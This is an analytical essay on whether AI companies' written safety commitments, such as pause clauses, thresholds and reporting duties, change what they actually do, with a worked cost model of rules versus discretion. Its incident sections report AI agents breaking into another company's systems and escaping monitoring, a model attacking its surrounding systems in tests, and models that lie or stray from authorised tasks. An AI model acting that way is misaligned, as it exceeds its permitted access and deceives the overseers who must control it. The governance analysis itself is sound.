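- In one field, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin.

Anthropic judged that none of the four lapses posed more than a minimal risk. The third could have mattered most, because a test that fails to draw out an ability can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic responded by tracking such gaps. For the other three lapses, it changed its policy, loosening two rules and clarifying one. One lesson was that it needed "to incorporate more flexibility into our policies".

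Anthropic's three-day delay harmed nobody, and outsiders would probably never have heard of it if the company had not disclosed it. Some of the new rules were probably better too, since rushing tests can make them worse. But a company that relaxes the rules it has trouble keeping will improve its compliance record without changing what it does.

### Stronger safeguards, and an edit eight days earlier

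On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and switched on its ASL-3 protections for the first time. It could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons enough to need those protections. Anthropic had not established that the model was that dangerous, but under version 2.2 of the policy, the doubt was enough to require the stronger safeguards. This is the best example so far of a company meeting a firm if-then commitment when it came due.

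Version 2.2 was eight days old, and its only recorded change had reduced the protection against insiders that the ASL-3 Security Standard required. The edit made no difference if Anthropic's security already met the old standard. Otherwise, the old text would have required Anthropic to hold the model back, and the edit allowed it to release the model without breaching its policy. Outsiders cannot tell which is true because Anthropic, with good reason, does not publish the details of its defences.

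The 2023 duty to define tests for ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model is a clearer case. Anthropic removed it on March 31, less than eight weeks before releasing a model it treated as ASL-3. Training a large model takes months, so the duty may already have come due before the removal.

### xAI's limit on lying

At the Seoul summit, xAI promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. It published a draft that month, but Gallagher, of the Midas Project, describes it as largely placeholders and counts the fuller August version as six months late.

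xAI's August framework allowed it to deploy a model only if the model lied in fewer than half of cases on the MASK test. A week later, according to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied in 71.9% of cases. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply because it had designed the model for coding.

Releasing a coding model is deploying it, so on a plain reading xAI broke its own rule. An exception for coding models has some merit, since programmers rarely ask a coding tool for its sincere opinions, but xAI could have written one into the framework the week before. Gallagher points out that a model that writes and runs code may be harder to control than a chatbot, which makes its honesty more important.

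xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. (Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but a figure "just below the threshold" must be the share of lies.) That release complied with the rule. An outsider can say so with confidence, and can say almost as confidently that the earlier one did not, only because xAI published a number. Both releases predate California's SB 53, so xAI faced no penalty under that law for ignoring its own limit.

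### Google's week without a report

Google's framework commits the company to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

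That looks like a material increase. When the Midas Project asked where the new risk evaluations were, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later said that further safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on 3.1 Pro all along, and that the public had used the newer model for seven days while Google cited tests of the older one.

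The inference is plausible, but the evidence for late publication is stronger than the evidence for a missed test. The quoted commitment requires Google to evaluate, and Google says it did. Whether Deep Think counted as a new model matters more under SB 53's disclosure rules, which had taken effect six weeks earlier.

Google had been late before, with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It released the model in March 2025, labelled it experimental, and published a model card (the usual summary of a model's tests and limits) about three weeks later. Google had accepted the White House commitment to public reporting, but that commitment set no deadline, so the delay is hard to call a breach.

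In the same month as the Deep Think release, OpenAI and its critics disagreed about whether GPT-5.3-Codex had the safeguards the Preparedness Framework required, and the dispute remains unresolved.

### Anthropic's pause clause, two weeks after a close call

If a model could fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and rested on assessments "more subjective than we would like".

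Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. When it launched the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised such a report for every clearly more capable successor, so it avoided relying wholly on its own doubtful judgement about the threshold. The promise's trigger was easier to meet and harder to dispute than the threshold.

Fourteen days later, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which removed the general duty to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original, said the old text had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted in Gallagher). He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls under that pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

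Karnofsky's account is unusually direct evidence that a firm clause can affect a company. It also suggests that the clause may affect how the company judges whether the trigger has been met, as well as its safeguards. Anthropic must have still treated the old duty as real in February, because otherwise there would have been no pressure. But it replaced the clause before the duty was tested, so nobody found out whether it would have paused.

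### OpenAI and Astra

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's unreleased models broke into another company's systems. OpenAI immediately stopped its research clusters from running frontier models that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then cleared each type of work separately. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

The Preparedness Framework did not tie a pause to an incident, and its security rules for High models at most implied a pause. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

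OpenAI applied the framework on August 7, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in a different model, Astra. It had reached that conclusion only the night before. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a single broad instruction. OpenAI paused all Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and limits on network access.

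Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required this slowdown, which is partly right. OpenAI had to add safeguards during development for a model it expected to reach Critical, and it did so. But the order to "halt further development" does not clearly cover a model that only might be Critical, and OpenAI did not halt all development. If the order did apply, OpenAI could argue that it specified the necessary controls on the day it announced the finding, which would have ended the halt almost immediately.

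Eleven days later, a significant number of research workloads were still on hold, along with the largest reinforcement learning run OpenAI had planned. New monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI acknowledged "delays to frontier research".

The big run resumed on August 28. On September 1, OpenAI formally designated Astra Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI had already set the new security requirements, so the halt clause did not require it to stop work.

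OpenAI published some evidence for its judgement. In tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test based on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI also planned to restrict the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers at first. These results are encouraging, but the framework sets no figure to compare them with, so outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's judgement that the safeguards are sufficient.

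On August 18, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework, while its largest run was on hold under the existing version. It told Axios that its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. The timing invites suspicion because the framework was facing its first serious test. OpenAI published no replacement before it released Astra, so it did not loosen the published text to permit the release, but it did write the detailed security requirements as events unfolded.

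The staff who apply the framework may also have changed shortly before. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

On September 28, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that it showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

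OpenAI may have been obliged to hold the model back. If the model was as capable as the first Astra, it needed safeguards that sufficiently minimised the risk, which is harder to show for a model that strays from its instructions. But the framework sets no threshold for alignment, and Jain referred to the company's standards. The framework seems to have allowed OpenAI to release the model anyway, since its chief executive could have found the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI held back only briefly, releasing GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

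### A report on time, and a sceptical reviewer

Anthropic has had to publish a Risk Report every three to six months since version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026. It met the deadline for its second report, which runs to 186 pages and came out on August 14, but the report partly used thresholds that Anthropic had recently changed. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons that are new since the previous report. The latest change to the research threshold took effect on July 8, and METR later assessed the company's models as of July 15.

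In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

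If METR is right, Anthropic's reassuring conclusion will stop holding as its models improve, unless its methods improve too. The review also distinguishes meeting a duty to report from having good evidence for the report. Anthropic had met its duty, but meeting the policy's deadline does not show that the evidence is good.

The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A veto does not fit the Responsible Scaling Policy's terms for required reviews, so Anthropic probably arranged this one voluntarily.

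The report may also have revealed a breach of Anthropic's promise to keep its ASL-3 protections. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, Anthropic disclosed that it took eleven months to notice a gap in one of its filters against help with chemical and biological weapons. Whether the gap broke this promise depends on what the remaining safeguards caught.

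### Anthropic's six-week delay

When OpenAI slowed down in August 2026, Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough for it to carry on, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment. Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard than it then met. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that no incident had prompted the delay.

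The pretraining delay was one of several measures. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff from work on new capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, having moved dozens in earlier months. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and limited the internal use of one model until it had tested it further. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for capabilities research.

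Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy did not clearly require the training delay. By its own account, Anthropic met the condition about highly capable models, but it did not obviously meet either condition about rivals. Amodei described American developers as rarely more than a few months apart, which comes close to saying Anthropic had no clear lead. A rival's loss of control over its agents in July also counted against there being strong evidence of care across the industry. Anthropic was using its freedom to pause in other cases, which it had spelled out in version 3.1. The pause on releases may have been closer to an obligation if the filters in question were among the ASL-3 protections Anthropic had promised to keep.

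Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described these measures as "voluntary and unilateral". He also rejected a general halt to AI development, arguing that AI can be built safely, and added in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That sentence has the same form as Brackwater's "We will pause if we judge the risk unacceptable". The condition for ending the delay is similar, since Anthropic will extend it if not satisfied with its own progress by January.

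Outsiders cannot easily check how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and planned to spend the time on the next stage anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public pretence. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after its stock market debut, which followed a record offering that raised $81 billion. However, Anthropic had already told investors in its offering documents about a delay of more than a month to improve protection against theft, which may have been the same delay.

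Anthropic delayed a training run by six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a research group, forecasts that this will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, about 5% to 7% of that time. Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that Anthropic did not stop its research, so staff can keep finding better methods and the model starts training later but from a better position. Lifland thinks the forecast of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low.

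In the same model of AI progress, the 14-day wait matters more. If Anthropic applied it throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development, Lifland expects median delays of about two weeks to the full automation of AI research and about four weeks to the automation of nearly all office work. These estimates depend on many uncertain assumptions, and nobody can check them by observing what would have happened without the wait.

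Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, though he conceded that smaller-scale research would let Anthropic make up "some (but far from all)" of the time. Lifland's number is consistent with this, because a company can lose customers during a delay that does little to postpone danger. The number also doesn't account for the stated purpose of the delay. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date.

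Amodei hopes to "formalize" the measures over time. Anthropic's policy on the pace of development is due in January 2027, the same month the delayed run may start. Until Anthropic adopts written terms that require a specific action under a stated condition, it can end the delay or the 14-day wait without breaking any obligation.

### Why the record cannot show what the wording did

Anthropic carried on in August 2026 but slowed down in November under the same version of its policy, so the wording cannot explain the change. Over those months, Anthropic's models improved, OpenAI slowed down first, several companies admitted that their models had broken into outside systems, and Anthropic listed its shares. Any of these could have contributed to the change.

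OpenAI's case has the same problem, since OpenAI might have treated Astra just as carefully under a framework that used "may". Its wording on Critical models was firm, but the company was also recovering from a public security failure and preparing to sell shares. It dates its two-week training pause from the July incident, not from the finding about Astra, so it was willing to stop some work without a clause requiring it to.

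Companies also choose their own wording, which can make firm promises look more effective than they are. A cautious company may write a firm promise because it already intends to pause. In that case, its caution explains both the promise and the pause. A company that expects to break a promise can remove it first, as Anthropic's critics suspect it did in February 2026.

Selective publicity can also make permissive wording look more effective than it is. Suppose that twenty companies each build a dangerous model. Ten have promised to pause, and ten have said only that they may. Five in each group pause, so the wording has made no difference. All ten pauses reach the news because companies like to announce their caution, and watchdogs expose the five companies that broke a promise. Nobody writes about the five that said "may" and carried on, since they broke no promise. Among the published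 cases, half the companies with firm wording paused, compared with all of those with permissive wording, so a reader could conclude that permissive wording works better.

The record consists of about a dozen episodes at four companies, and most of what is known about them comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic volunteered in 2024 that it had run some tests late. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI disclosed only about a third of the occasions when it lost control of agents. Even outsiders with privileged access can publish only part of what they learn. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that evaluators had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help other developers. To find out whether the wording of commitments changes conduct, researchers would need to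 know about unreported cases, including models that nearly crossed a threshold and times when executives considered a pause and decided against it.

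## Should safety commitments leave room for discretion?

Safety commitments should let companies choose how to make a model safe, but give them much less freedom to decide whether it is too dangerous to continue. Nobody can specify the right safeguards years in advance, so rules about them need room to change. The need for flexibility is a poor reason to let the company that profits from a release also judge whether the release is safe. A firm duty to pause is hardest to justify for a careful company with careless rivals, because pausing may hurt the company a lot while doing little to protect the public.

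### What a lone pause would achieve

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, defended the February 2026 rewrite by saying that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes. The rewritten policy likewise argues that if Anthropic paused alone, it would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier, and the least careful developers would set the pace. Kaplan added that if Anthropic continued while its rivals did too, it would not be "contributing any additional risk to the ecosystem".

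Whether Kaplan is right about the added risk depends on the danger. For misuse, such as getting help with a pathogen, one more model may add little risk if a rival's model already offers the same help. But each company that trains a poorly understood model runs its own risk of losing control of it. Suppose Brackwater and Anthropic each have a 5% chance of losing control of a model, independently of each other. The chance that at least one of them does is 9.75%. If Anthropic alone paused, that chance would fall to 5%, a reduction of almost half, for as long as the pause lasted.

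Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. He argues that companies know too little to choose binding promises about future models well, and may later regret them. He might think differently if there were broad political will to treat AI like nuclear power, but without it he fears that "overreaching" can do harm. According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky says he has written down the circumstances in which he would favour a unilateral pause. Publishing them would let outsiders check whether they had arisen, without obliging Anthropic to act.

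### Tests that give no clear answer

Anthropic's experience with biology supports Karnofsky's point about information. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models appear before such studies finish.

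Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, concluded that "specifying crisp thresholds years in advance in a sensible way was extremely hard". OpenAI similarly thinks it is difficult to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation, because each new level of capability brings unfamiliar complexity.

Safeguards can be as hard to specify as tests. The research organisation RAND describes a security standard, SL5, that would stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND says meeting it is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. If a company promised to pause until it met SL5, the length of the pause would depend on a government that had not committed to helping.

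This is a good argument against fixing every safeguard in advance. It is a weaker argument for discretion over what triggers them, because a rule can also cover cases where the tests are unclear. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, for example, required Anthropic to treat a model as dangerous unless the company could show otherwise, and Anthropic followed that rule with Claude Opus 4.

In their GovAI analysis of the rewrite, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund write that Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, falling behind its competitors. It could have kept the promise and used its escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and added other measures, as it did. They prefer the last option, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would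 ever pause.

Williams and Freund's argument shows that an open retreat is better than a hidden one, but not that Anthropic had to retreat so far. They themselves name some firm promises it could have made, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain level of capability.

### Promises that bind when they hurt

A promise to pause makes a difference only when a company would not otherwise pause. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, objected to Anthropic's staff after the rewrite that people need to be able to rely on commitments "when the environment is not favourable". Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast, like Odysseus. Odysseus expected to want to steer towards the Sirens, so he had his crew tie him up beforehand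 to take away that choice.

Karnofsky trusts the later decision more because the company will know more by then. When a model is ready, executives have test results they lacked when they wrote the policy. But they also have a finished product and customers waiting for it, so the company has more to gain from deciding wrongly, which is the problem Habryka's comparison points to.

Ó hÉigeartaigh also complained that Anthropic and its staff had used the earlier wording to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments had more appetite for strict regulation. Thomas acknowledged that the policy had played some role in recruitment, and that many employees, including himself, had presented the promises as more "ironclad" than they were. He disagreed about regulation, arguing that Anthropic had hoped a successful trial would make such rules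 more likely to become law, and that a failed trial would leave no bad law behind. Both accounts could be true, and nobody can now find out whether governments would have acted sooner without the voluntary promises.

Habryka and Mowshowitz argue that a company should face consequences for breaking a promise, even when breaking it is right, because otherwise no one can rely on its next promise. Neither thinks Anthropic should have paused merely because it had said it would. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable", and Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for admitting the change in advance. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic now has "no commitments, only statements of intent". That is a little overstated, since Anthropic still has duties to publish reports by set dates and met the first deadline for a new one. But it fairly describes the wording on pauses outside the scenarios involving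 rivals.

Without a firm threshold, a company may also not notice when it should stop. Chris Painter of METR worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger rises gradually and no single step sets off an alarm. Each model looks only slightly riskier than the last, which the company released without disaster.

### The charge of self-interest

Anthropic judges its own safeguards while under heavy commercial pressure. Its stock market debut valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has warned that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

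The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a public statement attacking Anthropic on November 18, 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic "has quietly weakened its safety pledges" while using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public", and concludes that the company "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed it by November 24.

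Alongside the statement, CAIS accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage, of dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, and of lobbying to weaken safety bills (summarised in Constantin 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

"Quietly" doesn't fairly describe the February rewrite, which Anthropic announced and explained at length. The statement is also stronger as evidence of lost trust than as an argument for any particular rule. Its signers include both safety researchers and "accelerationists", who want companies to build AI as fast as possible, so they are unlikely to agree on a pause clause. The statement includes no request for Anthropic to restore one.

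Anthropic does not appear to have replied to the statement directly, but twelve days later Amodei answered the accusation of racing in his essay on pacing AI development. He wrote that Anthropic's "Race to the Top" means showing that responsible practices are possible and giving rivals a reason to copy them. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. He concedes that this works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. But he says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

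In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that Anthropic's strategy also draws others into a race to superintelligence. Amodei's argument implies that if rivals copy Anthropic's good practices, they may copy its decision to drop a promise too, as Williams and Freund fear.

### A rule against a judgement, in numbers

An invented example helps show when a crude rule does better than well-informed leaders. Suppose that 20% of new models are dangerous, that releasing a dangerous model does society 100 units of harm, and that pausing any model does 10. A binding rule requires a company to pause any model that fails a fixed test. The test misses 10% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 30% of safe ones. Leaders with discretion never pause a safe model, but they release 40% of the dangerous ones. The table shows the results for 100 models.

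| | Binding test | Leaders with discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models released | 2, costing 200 | 8, costing 800 |
| Dangerous models paused | 18, costing 180 | 12, costing 120 |
| Safe models paused | 24, costing 240 | None |
| Total cost | 620 | 920 |
| Expected loss per model | 6.2 | 9.2 |

The test is poor, since 24 of the 42 models it stops are safe. Using it still gives the better result because the loss from stopping a safe model is only 10, while the loss from releasing a dangerous one is 90 greater than the loss from pausing it.

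If leaders release a share *r* of dangerous models, their expected loss per model is 0.2 × (100*r* + 10(1 − *r*)), or 2 + 18*r*. That is lower than 6.2 only when *r* is below about 23%. The result also depends on the other assumptions, so each row below changes one of them and keeps the rest fixed.

| Assumption | In the example | Discretion wins if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that leaders release | 40% | Below 23% |
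| Models that are dangerous | 20% | Below 10% |
| Cost of releasing a dangerous model | 100 | Below 50 |
| Cost of a pause | 10 | Above 20 |
| Safe models the test wrongly stops | 30% | Above 67.5% |
| Dangerous models the test misses | 10% | Above 27% |

Kaplan's argument is mostly about how much harm a release would do. If a careless rival is about to release a similar model and more than half of the harm would happen anyway, Anthropic's own release adds less than 50, and discretion is the better choice. Discretion might also be better if a pause deprived the world of Anthropic's safety research, because the loss from pausing could then exceed 20. But a pause might influence rivals too. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal that could have galvanised others to act, in which case carrying on does more harm than Anthropic's own model causes.

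People who expect a catastrophe will rate the harm from a dangerous release far above 100. At 1,000, leaders would have to release fewer than about 11% of dangerous models to do better than the test. That threshold never falls below 10%, the share of dangerous models the test misses, however high the harm is rated.

The example assumes that the company obeys the rule. If it ignored the test in a random 22% of the cases where it had to pause, it would do as badly as the leaders with discretion. So Williams and Freund are right that a rule loses much of its value if the company won't follow it. But the example also favors discretion by assuming that leaders never stop a safe model, which real leaders would sometimes do.

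Nobody has measured any of these quantities for a real AI company. The two sides probably disagree most about the first row, and a company has strong incentives to rate its own judgement highly.

### Designs in between

A company could bind itself to pause after a failed test unless it first publishes its reasons for going ahead. This resembles Bradner's SHOULD, with the reasons made public. In the example, an exception for a safe model saves 10 and one for a dangerous model adds 90, so exceptions help only if more than 90% are for safe models. Only 57% of the models that the test stops are safe, so leaders would need to be much better than chance at picking them out. Having to publish the reasons should discourage the weakest exceptions, although a confident company might still publish bad reasons.

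Someone outside the company could instead judge whether the trigger has been met. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a law under which each large developer would hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to it. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, a system would rate evaluators and assign them, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*. That would remove one way for Brackwater to evade "We must pause if an outside tester reports X".

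In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committing Anthropic to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has since begun working with such a team, whose job is to check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess the models. Amodei did not give the team the power to order a pause, so the company still makes that decision.

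A delay before amendments take effect would limit a company's power to release itself from a promise. If Brackwater had to publish any loosening of its policy 90 days before it took effect, it could not delete its pause clause the week before a bad report. Changes that tighten the policy could apply immediately. Anthropic loosened its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, so even a 30-day delay would have kept the old standard in force at the release.

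A notice period would also have been practical for the February 2026 rewrite. Thomas wrote that many staff had been able to see drafts of something very similar for at least three months. Anthropic could have published a draft at the same time, and the critics who felt misled could have objected before the board approved the rewrite.

A duty that depends on what rivals do can also be stricter or looser according to its default, the safeguards that apply when nobody knows what rivals are doing. GovAI points out that Anthropic's old policy defaulted to strong safeguards and its new one defaults to weaker ones.

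Companies could instead sign a joint promise that takes effect only once all of them have signed. If Brackwater and its two closest rivals each agreed to pause when an assigned tester reports X, none of them would be bound alone. Amodei warns that some coordination of this kind is "legally challenging" and needs government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Companies outside the agreement, including those in other countries, could also continue while the signatories paused.

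### Amodei's law and OpenAI's shared limits

Amodei and OpenAI both published proposals on November 30, 2026, that would take some of these decisions away from individual companies. Amodei wants legislation with at least five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace frontier development. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from being sued for harm they cause.

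The speed limit would make a developer wait before using a new frontier model to build the next one. Amodei suggests that the law require 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself (Parekh 2026, in *AI*). A waiting period has the advantage that nobody has to decide whether a model is dangerous, since an inspector would only have to check dates and records of use. But it delays a dangerous model without stopping it, so it helps only if the company looks for problems during the wait and acts on what it finds.

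Anthropic can end its own wait whenever it likes. The wait covers only a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", and the wording lets Anthropic decide which models qualify. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon.

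OpenAI proposed in a post that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, concluded in a commentary that the post was a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

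OpenAI offers one measure of progress, perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely options, so a lower score is better. Anyone with suitable access to a model can calculate its perplexity, and the scores are comparable if everyone uses the same text and divides it up the same way. This makes perplexity far easier to check than "highly capable". But it measures ability rather than danger, so two models could score the same even if only one has learned to break into computers. OpenAI would tie the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do, which matters more directly.

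OpenAI uses firm language once, when it says it "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control of the future, and calls this a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make. Its principles are worded in terms of what "should" happen. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* promises concrete proposals on pacing "soon". Amodei's outline is more specific about what companies would have to do and who would monitor them, though it is not yet a bill.

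Neither proposal satisfies people who think alignment needs many years of extra work. Lifland argues that America's lead over China is much too short to allow for that work, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research first, to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

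### Would such rules protect the leading companies?

When Anthropic published its proposals in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance. The signers of the November statement did accuse it of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". The worry is reasonable. Auditors, secure buildings and embedded evaluators cost a small developer about as much as a large one, so they take up more of its budget. A limit on progress could also give newcomers less chance to overtake today's leaders. And if the leading companies write the standard for "sufficient" safeguards, they will probably write one that they already meet.

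The objection is weaker against some rules than others. A law that covers only frontier developers does not apply to a start-up with a modest model. A waiting period that applies only to models at the very front would delay the leader most. Suppose Brackwater is 60 days ahead of its nearest rival and has to wait 90 days before using its new model for research. If the rival's model is exempt because it only matches Brackwater's, the rival can start using its model 30 days before Brackwater can. If both have to wait, Brackwater keeps its lead. Whether the rule entrenches the leader therefore depends on how legislators would define the models that must wait.

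A company can also benefit from a rule that the public needs, so its motive doesn't settle whether the rule is good. A more useful test is whether the rule would require the company to do more than it already does voluntarily. Amodei's waiting period would, since 60 days is more than four times as long as Anthropic's current wait. OpenAI hasn't named a specific limit, so no one can yet tell whether its limits would too.
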